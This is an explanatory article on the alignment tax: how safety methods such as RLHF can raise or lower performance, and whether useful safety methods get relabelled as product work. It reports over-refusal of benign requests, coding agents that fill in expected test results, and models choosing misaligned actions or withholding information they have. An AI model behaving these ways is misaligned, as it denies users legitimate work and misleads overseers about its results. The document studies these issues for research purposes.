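# Negative alignment tax and the commercial absorption of AI safety methods

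## What an alignment tax is and how it can be negative

An alignment tax is the extra money or time, or the loss of performance, that comes from making an AI system aligned, compared with building a similar system without that effort. Some researchers call it a safety tax. The tax can be negative, because some methods that make a system safer also make it more useful or cheaper. Some writers on AI safety argue that companies quickly adopt methods with a negative tax and then treat them as ordinary product work, while methods with a positive tax are still called safety research. Absorption is this move from safety research into product development, with a change in who owns the method, what it is called or who gets credit for it.

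### Alignment, capability and usefulness

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. Capability is what the system can do when it tries, and researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Usefulness is how much customers value the system, and it depends on both alignment and capability. Usefulness and capability differ most visibly in a base model, a language model trained so far only to predict text.

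In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 with further training, and printed replies from both models. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced more requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began by explaining that people went to the moon. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said GPT-3 replied this way because its training had it predicting how such a line would continue on a random webpage. On a webpage, a line like that may well appear in a list of similar ones.

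GPT-3 very probably had the knowledge for a proper answer. OpenAI described the further training as a way to "unlock" capabilities the model already had but that were hard to reach without careful prompting. It reasoned that the training could teach only limited new ability because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. If that is right, the training made the model much more useful with little change in capability, by getting it to attempt the task.

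This is alignment in a fairly modest sense. A model can become much better at following instructions without anyone finding out whether it also behaves well on answers its developers don't inspect, as "including when nobody checks" requires. Some definitions also count part of what customers pay for as alignment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Since that definition includes helpfulness, it would be odd if alignment never made a product better.

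### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most cited case of a negative tax, is one kind of post-training. It pushes a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, applied it to GPT-3 in three steps:

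1. **Demonstrations.** Hired labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and the data set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. **A reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model that gives any answer a score.
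3. **Reinforcement learning.** The first model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm called PPO adjusted the first model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The second step has a simple standard form. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The fit treats the probability that a labeller prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

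$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

and adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labellers' choices as well as possible. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way; a lead of two points means about 88%. Nothing in the equation separates safety from helpfulness. A labeller who ranks a refusal above a bomb recipe and a labeller who ranks a clear summary above a rambling one are supplying the same kind of data, and it all ends up in one score.

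Developers now run several such stages in sequence. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline as supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, often follows. This stage can reward only the final answer (outcome supervision) or each step of the model's reasoning (process supervision).

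### Where the term comes from

The idea of an alignment tax predates the phrase. In February 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, published an entry on the website Arbital, now kept on the Alignment Forum, about two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the corner-cutting project took three years, the careful one would take at least eighteen months more.

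His evidence was an analogy with rockets, where most of the cost goes into keeping them from exploding, and with the nearly bug-free code that NASA wrote for some projects at a hundred times the cost per line. These cases make a delay believable but are little help in estimating its length for AI, so the 50% is best read as his judgement.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, supplied the name two years later. His short post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) links to his talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists a 2019 EA Global talk by Christiano as the first attested use and says he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (Shah, 2019) reports that Christiano applied the tax only to alignment and put whether a system is good at what it is trying to do in a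 separate category, competence.

Christiano saw two strategies for dealing with the tax. The first is for companies and governments to pay it, which the discussion site LessWrong describes as bearing the extra cost and not deploying a system until it is aligned. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry lists persuading individual developers and coordinating between groups as ways to achieve this. The second is to reduce the tax until developers would be willing to pay it anyway. Researchers can speed up work on the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align, or make the existing kinds easier to align.

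A negative tax exceeds the goal of the second strategy, since a developer then doesn't have to sacrifice anything for alignment. It also falls outside the range that LessWrong describes, which runs from "no tax", where alignment doesn't reduce performance, to "max tax", where it eliminates performance entirely.

### Leike's three taxes

Around the start of 2023, Leike distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in a post titled *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. One is the performance tax, a loss of performance relative to an unaligned baseline. It applies to each capability separately, so the same model can do worse than the baseline at translation and better at something else.

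A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power, and payment for human feedback. Leike made what he called a pretty rough guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost does not depend on the model's size, so the same work would be a smaller share of a larger model's cost. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which covers a method of adding synthetic text to a model's pretraining data, similarly defines the tax to include how complex a method is to implement.

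The third is a time-to-deployment tax, the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. OpenAI's pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of the post, the company could get a pretty good model in three months, mostly by reusing data and code. Leike warned against extrapolating from that trend, because once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will want AI help in judging it, and the infrastructure for that was still under development.

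Lost points on a benchmark are hard to put a price on, so Leike proposed converting them into inference compute, the computing power that it takes to run a finished model. If the aligned model needs T% more of it to get back to the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. One way to spend the extra compute is to sample several answers and keep the best. A model that must always produce two answers where the unaligned model produces one uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. Suppose instead that it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest. Compute then comes to

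$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$$

times the original, a tax of 30%. Leike's post has 40% for this case, which doesn't fit his own definition: it counts all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model would have produced one of them anyway. (Counted that way, the first case would come to 200%.)

The same conversion can also produce a negative tax. If the unaligned model needs the better of two answers to match a single answer from the aligned model, the aligned model needs half the compute, a tax of −50%. The method assumes that someone can identify the best answer and that sampling more answers helps. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, resampling cannot recover the loss.

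How large a tax a developer can bear depends on what the AI system is used for. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling to customers who can easily switch. But he thought a developer could afford a much larger tax on AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%. Delay would matter more for these systems, because alignment research that falls behind capabilities would force a slowdown or a pause.

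Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier made a similar division. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as rival systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later, or not much later. These roughly match Leike's taxes, but Leike compares an aligned model with its own unaligned version, while Kokotajlo compares a system with its competitors. A developer with a big lead could therefore stay competitive despite a large tax, and one that is far behind could lose even with a negative tax. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first AI past a certain level improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, so a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it is 100 days late.

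### The tax as a difference in scores

Machine-learning papers tend to measure something narrower. Sun and colleagues take the model's score before safety training and subtract its score afterwards. In simplified notation,

$$\text{tax} = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

where $S_{\text{before}}$ is the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests and $S_{\text{after}}$ is its score on the same tests once safety training is over. A fall from 70 to 67 is a tax of 3. A rise from 70 to 74 is a tax of −4: on those tests, the model came out of safety training better than it went in.

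Some definitions don't allow for a negative tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts only a drop in reasoning performance, so a gain counts as no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes the result before anyone has tested for it.

Under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", Askell and colleagues left open whether alignment would hurt or improve a model's performance, and they found both effects. They used a mild method, a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, it lowered scores slightly at every size.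 Whether the tax was positive or negative therefore depended on the model's size and the test, even though the method stayed the same.

The measured tax also depends on the starting point. The formula above uses the pretrained model as its baseline, but Sun and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Their experiments therefore measure a marginal tax, the performance lost when more safety training is added, rather than the total tax from all the safety training so far. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose a base model scores 50, instruction training raises its score to 65, and further safety training lowers it to 62. The total tax is −12, and the marginal tax of the last stage is 3. People could correctly cite this model to claim either that alignment doesn't reduce performance or that it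 does. Safety itself may not account for even the 3-point loss, since Sun and colleagues list the choice of data, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks among the other possible causes.

Leike noted that standard benchmarks measure usability poorly, and that on usability the tax relative to base models had been strongly negative for most uses. GPT-3's reply about the moon landing would not lower its score on a multiple-choice test.

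In the same way, benchmarks can miss over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Leike's example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safeguards hindered some legitimate uses. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measures the tax through refusals. In a test covering 16 countries, instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, a tax of 11.5 percentage points. This measure counts every additional refusal as part of the tax, though developers may have wanted some of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety, people's preferences and task performance together, without assuming that one must fall as another rises.

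Those three measures together would still not measure delay. Under the formula, two methods that leave a model's score at 70 both have a tax of zero, even if one takes a week and the other takes nine months.

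## The claim that useful safety methods stop being called safety

In its strongest form, the absorption claim is that safety research gets the least credit for its most successful methods. When a safety method has a negative tax, customers prefer the improved product, so the company adopts the method quickly. Product engineers take it over, and the company presents the result as a better model. The researchers who developed the method go back to unsolved problems. Anyone who later looks at AI safety finds mostly high-tax methods that companies avoid, and concludes that safety has a high tax and has achieved little.

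The claim has three parts. The first is that companies adopt safety methods sooner when the methods also improve the product. The second is that credit and ownership pass to product teams after adoption. The third is that the work people still call safety is mostly work with a positive alignment tax.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. A company could adopt a useful method within months and leave it with its safety team, under its old name. The work still called safety could be costly even if nobody renamed anything, because safety researchers might prefer costly problems.

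*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that advance both, suggests why companies might adopt alignment methods quickly. It tells capabilities researchers that alignment work can help get a product launched. Alignment researchers can increase the impact of their work by getting it into leading models. Both groups would then want the same methods in use, but these incentives don't show how quickly companies actually adopted them.

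### How relabelling would distort the record

Suppose researchers have developed 20 safety methods. Ten have a tax of −10% and ten have a tax of +8%. Companies adopt all ten of the useful methods and two of the costly ones, so 12 of the 20 are in use. The mean tax is

$$\frac{10 \times (-10\%) + 10 \times 8\%}{20} = -1\%$$

Now suppose everyone starts calling the ten useful methods product work. An observer who counts only the methods still called safety will find ten, with a mean tax of +8%, and two of them in use. The methods haven't changed, but safety appears to carry a high tax that companies are unwilling to accept.

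The size of the error depends on how many methods stop being called safety methods. If only five of the useful ones do, the observer counts 15 methods, with a mean tax of +2% and seven in use. The error in the mean also depends on people renaming useful methods more often than costly ones. If they renamed both at the same rate, the mean would stay at about −1%.

For a company deciding what to adopt next, +8% is still the right figure, because each of the eight methods that nobody uses yet has that tax. So the observer is right about the marginal tax, though not about the total.

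An undercount like this could help explain why alignment research seems slow. In *AI capabilities research seems to be outpacing AI alignment research* (2023), the software designer and researcher Andy Matuschak wrote that alignment had had "a few smallish wins". He described his view as mostly an impression from about 15 years of passively watching both fields. Relabelling would distort this kind of impression, since a passive observer mostly notices work that has "alignment" in its name.

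Matuschak also recorded an objection from Matthew Barnett, who suggested that if capabilities research were really pulling ahead, each generation of models should be more misaligned than the last, and that people aren't seeing this. Matuschak thought the likely explanation was that companies had only recently started trying hard to align their models. Barnett's test is based on the models themselves, so unlike a count of research projects, it doesn't depend on what anyone calls the methods. But it works only if people can tell how aligned a model is, including when nobody is checking.

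*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a similar approach and comes to a mixed view. It argues, from intuition as its title suggests, that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including compliance with written specifications of their intended behaviour, but that the improvement has been too small for the higher stakes of greater capability. Alignment can improve a lot compared with older models and still fall behind what newer models require. Counting the absorbed methods as safety work would therefore correct the record of past improvement without reducing what is still required.

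### The AI effect

AI researchers have complained for decades about a similar pattern, known as the AI effect, in which people stop calling a technique AI as soon as it works. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this complaint in answers published by Oxford University Press (2014), adding that some techniques in routine software and robotics were once exciting frontiers of AI research. Reading printed text by computer was once a core problem in the field, but most people now regard it as ordinary engineering.

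Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a version closer to the absorption claim. He wrote that when an AI project made a useful discovery, the discovery usually split off into a new scientific or commercial specialty with its own name. Outsiders then asked why the central field was making so little progress. This is the same counting error as in the example of the 20 methods.

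The comparison isn't exact, because under the AI effect any technique that succeeds stops being called AI. Applied to the example, that rule would remove all 12 methods in use, whether or not they have an alignment tax, and leave the observer with the eight that haven't been adopted. The absorption claim instead predicts that methods with an alignment tax are still called safety after companies adopt them.

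OpenAI's guardrails fit that prediction fairly well. Guardrails restrict what a product will do, so they probably have a positive tax for many customers. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that the team that built guardrails and monitoring for OpenAI's products was called Safety Systems.

A method can also become routine and still be called safety. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a post on the EA Forum, says that people once considered one of the techniques it lists "extremely sci-fi" and that the technique is now standard practice. The post still discusses it as safety work.

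The later history of the term "AI" is a further reason for caution. Companies used to avoid it, particularly when the field had a poor reputation, but many now use it prominently in their marketing. Companies have a reason to keep a name that helps sell a product, so they could also keep the word "safety" wherever customers are willing to pay for it.

### The case that people undercount alignment progress

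*Alignment and capabilities*, a question posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong, argues in effect that useful safety methods are undercounted. Its writer finds the usual distinction between alignment and capabilities fuzzy for two reasons, the first of which is about definitions. If alignment means getting a system to do what its programmers intend, and the programmers of a chess system intend it to win, then a system that wins more often is both more aligned and more capable.

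The other reason was that many methods proposed for alignment had also improved capabilities. Researchers at OpenAI had proposed debate as a safety method, with AI systems arguing for opposing answers in front of a judge. In their experiment, it also made image classification more accurate. RLHF was another example. In a later reply, the writer added training against adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), most methods for making models robust, and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. Companies want aligned systems because they are more useful, so the writer wondered whether people were usually right about which field was more neglected.

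I think most alignment researchers would say the chess argument proves too much, because it implies that any improvement in performance is an improvement in alignment.

A faster chip would count as alignment progress if it let a model give better answers. One respondent accepted that alignment research would be a subset of capabilities research if "capabilities" meant anything that makes AI more useful to a company. But the subset would be very small, since faster chips, better optimizers and new model designs make AI more useful without affecting what a system is trying to do.

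The examples of particular methods are harder to dismiss, and people disagree about them because they disagree about how long a method must keep working. Another respondent used "alignment" in what they called its original, strict sense, for methods that still work once AI is much more capable than people and human organizations. They said that progress on alignment in this sense had been much harder than progress on capabilities, and that the distinction between the two was not fuzzy at all. The questioner replied that RLHF had still made GPT-4 follow its users' and programmers' intentions more closely. They can both be right, because a method can work on today's models and fail on later ones. Commercial absorption would hide progress on current models, but most of that progress would never have counted as alignment in the strict sense.

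The same disagreement came up over *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, in which the alignment researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argued that Yudkowsky greatly overstates the difficulty of alignment. In the discussion that followed, one critic treated current methods as a remedy for chatbots that sometimes write offensive sentences, and doubted that those methods would also keep a protein-designing model from accidentally killing patients.

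A defender of RLHF objected that this minimised what the method had done, because it had also made models follow instructions more consistently, invent fewer facts and keep to the topic. That is a fair answer to the idea that RLHF only cleaned up models' language. The defender said developers could also apply RLHF directly to the protein designs, by rewarding those that a preference model rated highly, but thought that using it only on a model's language might have little effect on the model's biological work. The defender also accepted that RLHF can't be used where developers can't build a preference model, which is a large exception for anyone who thinks the hardest cases are those in which people can't judge the output.

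### When dropping the name is correct

The main objection to the absorption claim is that people may be right to stop calling these methods safety research. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI and still defends that work, but in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) he objects to vaguely associating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment. He thinks researchers should be able to argue that their work helps with an important failure. His examples include getting correct answers where human overseers can't easily judge them, and dealing with models that seem to have information they don't report.

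By this standard, two projects can use the same algorithm even though only one of them is alignment research. Christiano thought researchers needed to build basic solutions before they could make much progress on harder problems, and early RLHF served that purpose. Using RLHF years later to make a chatbot more pleasant might not help with any failure he considers important. If it doesn't, classifying the later project as product work doesn't hide any progress on alignment.

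Ngo goes further, arguing that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems and that applying the words to research causes confusion. A piece of research can affect both properties, often in ways that nobody foresees. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about which dangers are likely. He considers most machine-learning research to be neither alignment nor capabilities research, since it improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalize far.

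He proposed two scales in place of the usual division. One runs from improving a model's average behaviour to preventing its worst behaviour, which may be very rare. The other runs from engineering, which aims to make something work, to science that explains the model's internal reasoning. He reserved "alignment research" for work near the worst-case, scientific end of both scales and "capabilities research" for work near the opposite end. Routine preference training for a product mostly improves average behaviour, so it would presumably fall well outside alignment research, regardless of its alignment tax or which team runs it.

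One critic preferred to define alignment research as research whose main aim is to make AI aligned. Under that definition, a method can lose the name when someone uses it for another purpose. An engineer who uses RLHF to sell more subscriptions isn't doing alignment research, even if their code is identical to a safety team's. Ngo objected that readers would then have to find out a researcher's motives to classify a paper.

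These definitions matter for deciding what to study next. As one respondent to *Alignment and capabilities* pointed out, people who want to reduce the risk of extinction have little reason to work on problems that companies will almost certainly solve anyway. It makes sense for them to stop prioritizing a method once it is widely adopted, but that is no reason to stop counting it as a past achievement, since a method that makes models more honest still does so when a product team runs it. In the example of the 20 methods, the observer's figures are wrong only if the ten renamed methods still make systems safer.

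### Relabelling in the other direction

People can also call work safety when it doesn't deserve the name, a practice known as safetywashing. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for seeking methods that improve both safety and capability, but it calls the safetywashing of capability gains "a real and important ongoing concern".

Ngo thinks this has happened on a large scale. In *What just happened?* he argues that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic advanced capabilities under the name of alignment, and that the distinction between the two lost most of its meaning as a result. One of his examples is WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. He remembers John Schulman, who worked on it at OpenAI, presenting it as an alignment project, arguing roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Ngo describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor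 of ChatGPT.

His account of the reasons relies partly on memory, and the case is ambiguous because access to sources may well reduce a model's false answers without necessarily making it more honest. Ngo still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, but he has given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry and thinks "AI safety" is now mainly useful for describing a social group.

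Safetywashing would bias the count in the opposite direction. An observer might also count as safety ten methods that do nothing for safety, have a tax of −10% each and are all in use. Added to the original 20, these bring the mean tax to −4%, with 22 of the 30 methods in use. If people have also renamed the ten useful safety methods as product work, the observer counts only the ten costly methods and the ten mislabelled ones, and finds a mean tax of −1% with 12 of 20 in use. These match the true figures for the original 20 methods, but ten of the 12 methods counted as in use do nothing for safety.

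### What evidence each claim needs

To find out whether companies adopt useful methods faster, researchers would need a list of safety methods drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, perhaps from the research agendas of a single year. They would have to keep the methods that nobody adopted on the list and compare how long the others took to reach a product. They would also need to measure each method's tax before adoption, because companies improve the methods they use, as OpenAI did with its alignment pipeline, and a low tax may be a result of that. Even a clear difference in speed might have another cause, such as some methods' benefits being easier to measure.

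Establishing who owned a method requires records of which team ran it, who paid for it and how the company described it before and after release. Christiano reports one transfer of ownership at OpenAI, where the effort to put RLHF into production became a separate team. Credit requires separate evidence, because a product team can run a method that everyone still attributes to safety researchers. Disputes over how to classify research can also be about credit. TW123, an EA Forum user, suggested that people arguing over whether some work is alignment or capabilities are often really asking whether doing it makes someone a good person.

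Testing the claim about the methods still called safety would require a survey that measures the alignment tax of each one. If most of them turned out to have a positive tax, researchers would still have to show that relabelling was the reason. Christiano criticised the idea of an alignment community that deliberately avoids any problem whose solution would make AI more useful. Such a community would produce mostly methods with a positive tax even if none were relabelled.

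RLHF has not completely lost its safety label, at least among people who write about alignment. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* calls it the most prominent example of alignment work that also improves capabilities, and lists process supervision among topics that belong to both fields. It would take a survey to find out whether product teams and customers see these methods the same way.

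## The case for seeking safety methods that improve products

Some researchers see an opportunity in safety methods that improve products. If companies readily adopt such methods, safety researchers can look for more of them. *The case for a negative alignment tax* sets out this view at length. AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, published the post in September 2024.

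### Why a negative tax could be better than no tax

The post argues that companies stand to make so much money from more powerful AI that its arrival is practically inevitable, and that any plan that ignores this is unrealistic. It also argues that developers will adopt whatever they need to compete, whether or not they care about safety. Its example is RLHF, which all the leading companies use, probably more because it improves their products than because they worry about human extinction.

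Two methods could be equally good at preventing dangerous behaviour, while one has no effect on capability and the other increases it. LessWrong's entry on the alignment tax calls the first case the best possible one because developers have no reason to leave a system unaligned, though those indifferent to safety have no reason to align it either. A developer who leaves out the second method falls behind. The post's most extreme example is a hypothetical method that would eliminate the risk of extinction and be so useful that anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would have to adopt it.

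Suppose ten companies each run a system with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and a safety method would halve that chance. If the method does nothing for the product, perhaps only the three most careful companies will bother with it. The expected number of accidents is then

$$3 \times 0.05 + 7 \times 0.10 = 0.85$$

If the method also improves the product and all ten adopt it, the figure falls to 0.5. But more capable systems may be more dangerous. If the improvement raises each system's risk from 5% to more than 8.5%, the neutral method is better. The post acknowledges good reasons to worry about capability gains made in the name of safety, but argues that a taboo on them could backfire. It compares its proposal to differential technological development, Bostrom's idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones.

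A method with a negative alignment tax wouldn't remove every trade-off between performance and alignment. The post describes such a method as shifting the whole curve of possible combinations of the two, but a developer would still have to choose a point on the better curve, and could give up some alignment for a little more performance. The post calls the idea of a negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic" and says robust methods of this kind do not yet exist.

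### The survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio surveyed over one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers about the relationship between alignment and capabilities. About 70% disagreed, somewhat or strongly, with the statement that people should not do alignment research that has "some probability" of also advancing capabilities. About 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capabilities work than the survey found.

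One reader objected that both statements were too extreme to reveal much. "Some probability" could mean one in a million, and the first statement doesn't specify the size of the advance. "Mutually exclusive" means the goals don't overlap at all. A researcher could be very wary of advancing capabilities and still disagree with both statements. Given this wording, it is a little surprising that about 30% didn't disagree with the first, though some of them may have been neutral.

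The mistaken predictions are harder to explain by the extreme wording, which should have affected respondents' predictions as well as their answers, since both concerned the same statements. The mistakes suggest that alignment researchers overestimate how strongly their colleagues object to capabilities work. They are not evidence that methods with a negative tax exist, because the survey asked about attitudes.

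### Which methods would qualify

Another commenter doubted that a whole technique could have a negative tax. He gave the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Developers could have the agent check whether a plan will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Checking both takes slightly longer than checking only whether the plan will work, so the ethical check has a small positive tax even though the technique can also improve capability.

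Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, accepted this for techniques that developers can use for either goal. He distinguished them from techniques in which the capability gain is integral to producing the alignment gain, and gave RLHF as the best example. The argument works only if the two gains are inseparable, because if a competitor can adopt the planning step without the ethical check, competition will spread only the planning step.

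The post's other examples are process supervision and "prosocial" designs such as self-other overlap, which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. A follow-up from early 2025, AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, lists ten recent papers in which alignment supposedly improves performance. One of the better examples is Aligner, a small model that corrects a larger model's answers and makes them more helpful, harmless and honest, although running a second model takes extra compute.

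Some of the others are weak evidence. In one, a model repeatedly generates, recombines and refines candidate answers to planning problems, which is hard to recognise as a safety method. Another averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF to keep abilities that RLHF would otherwise erode. This is useful, but it reduces a positive tax rather than making it negative. AE Studio concedes that not every alignment technique will have a negative tax.

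The follow-up also draws an analogy with the F-16 fighter. Military leaders at first dismissed its designers' emphasis on low weight and agility as naive, but air forces around the world later bought the plane because it performed well. This is a single success chosen in hindsight, so it shows that an apparent constraint can become an advantage, but not how often.

Another objection is opportunity cost. One commenter argued that if a company can improve its model more cheaply in some other way, spending the money on alignment is still a positive tax. Rosenblatt replied that some alignment techniques may be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. This is plausible because far more people have already worked on raw performance, and the easy improvements there may be gone. The objection also matters less when researchers outside the company pay for the discovery. The company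 then pays only to adopt the method, so even a fairly small improvement can be worthwhile.

### Alignment as a condition of release and sale

The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion from a different premise in *Want to win the AGI race?* (March 2023). He expected the public and governments to prevent companies from deploying very powerful AI unless people were confident it was safe. Alignment could then determine whether a company can deploy its system.

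His main analogy was covid. In February 2020 he and others despaired because society seemed to be ignoring the virus, and a few weeks later America went into lockdown. He expected the response to AGI to be similarly late, intense and badly designed. Journalists would report experts' warnings, employees would object, national security officials would get involved, and a company's board would be reluctant to approve a release. Badly designed restrictions could even increase the commercial value of alignment by making society too cautious.

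Under this argument, a safety method can be profitable even if it makes a system perform worse. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion if released, but without a convincing safety case the company has only a 50% chance of being able to release it. Its expected income is then $5 billion. A method that secured the release but lowered income by 20% would raise that to $8 billion. Aschenbrenner also used 50%, noting that alignment would be extremely valuable commercially even if it were a big barrier in only half of the possible futures.

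He didn't think this required fears of extinction. A company could hardly deploy a future model throughout the economy if it couldn't reliably stop the model from breaking the law. But he thought current methods would fail on superhuman systems because they depend on people supervising the results, and people can't supervise 100,000 lines of code they don't understand. Companies would therefore need a solution clear enough to produce broad consensus that it works, and he wanted them to invest much more in finding one.

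He also wondered whether alignment methods that gave a company a competitive advantage would become trade secrets. If so, absorption would hide the methods as well as their origins, and the methods would not make other companies' systems safer.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, have since made the commercial argument more immediate. One forum commenter said alignment was probably the biggest bottleneck to selling them, since businesses don't want an agent that leaks personal information or writes code with the expected test results already filled in. Roman Leventov, a software engineer who uses coding agents, says in *Roman Leventov's Shortform* that he thinks alignment limits them more than capability does, because they can work for a long time without getting stuck but may go in a direction he doesn't want.

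He supervises the agent closely because his standards for the product, architecture and code quality are tedious to write down, and he often can't put them into words. This may be partly a capability problem, since an agent can try hard to do what a user wants and still be bad at working out what that is.

Leventov also predicted that AI engineers would take over "agentic alignment" from AI safety within a few months and turn it into a fashionable engineering topic.

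### Fitting safety into existing training

Researchers who can't find a method with a negative tax may still be able to make a method's tax small. *Alignment Pretraining* recommends designing safety methods to fit into companies' existing training pipelines. In its experiments, synthetic documents that show AI systems behaving well when facing high-stakes choices made up about 1% of the training text for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

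The researchers then gave the model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The added documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. The effect also persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without the documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them.

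This safety improvement had a small positive alignment tax. The average score on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when the researchers added the documents. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53% to 47% in the two versions that received the documents late in training, although the paper describes MMLU scores as largely unchanged. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

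Developers have no competitive reason to use a method like this, but it needs no new algorithm or model design, and they can apply it to a base model they already have. When the documents were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% when they were added throughout. A company that cares even a little about safety might be willing to do this much extra training. The results come from a small model answering multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence about agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* follows up the same idea, so at least one large developer has taken an interest.

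### Startups as a route to adoption

AE Studio also wants people to found more companies that advance alignment. Startups can raise money from investors who would never donate to a research charity. Their customers give feedback on small problems, which helps founders who can't tell whether they are making progress on alignment as a whole. People who build successful companies would later have the money and skills to support new ones.

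Rosenblatt accepts that most of these startups would fail and that founders might pursue whatever appeals to investors. He hopes investors who care about AI safety will think further ahead than most, and he considers rapidly expanding the number of such startups one of the most valuable steps available. AE Studio has a stake in this because it intends to incubate alignment startups.

Safety startups could also speed up AI in general. AE Studio argues that their contribution would be negligible because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. This is hard to reconcile with its argument for a negative tax, which depends on finding safety methods so useful that no competitor can do without them. A startup that found such a method would have a large effect on capabilities, and its founders would have to show that the safety benefit was even larger.

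### Whether a safe system becomes easier to build

One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* thought the post combined three different meanings of the tax. They concern transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution:

1. How much harder it is to build the safe transformative AI closest to current technology than the closest dangerous one.
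2. How much harder transformative AI is expected to be to build if it has to be safe than if it may be either safe or dangerous.
3. How much the average effort spent on alignment reduces the usefulness of AI.

The third can be negative while the first two remain positive, so the commenter thought it far too hasty to call a negative tax good news. Suppose a dangerous transformative system is ten years away and a safe one is fourteen. Alignment researchers then discover a method that improves every AI product and brings both dates forward by two years. The dangerous system still arrives four years before the safe one, and people now have only eight years to prepare for it.

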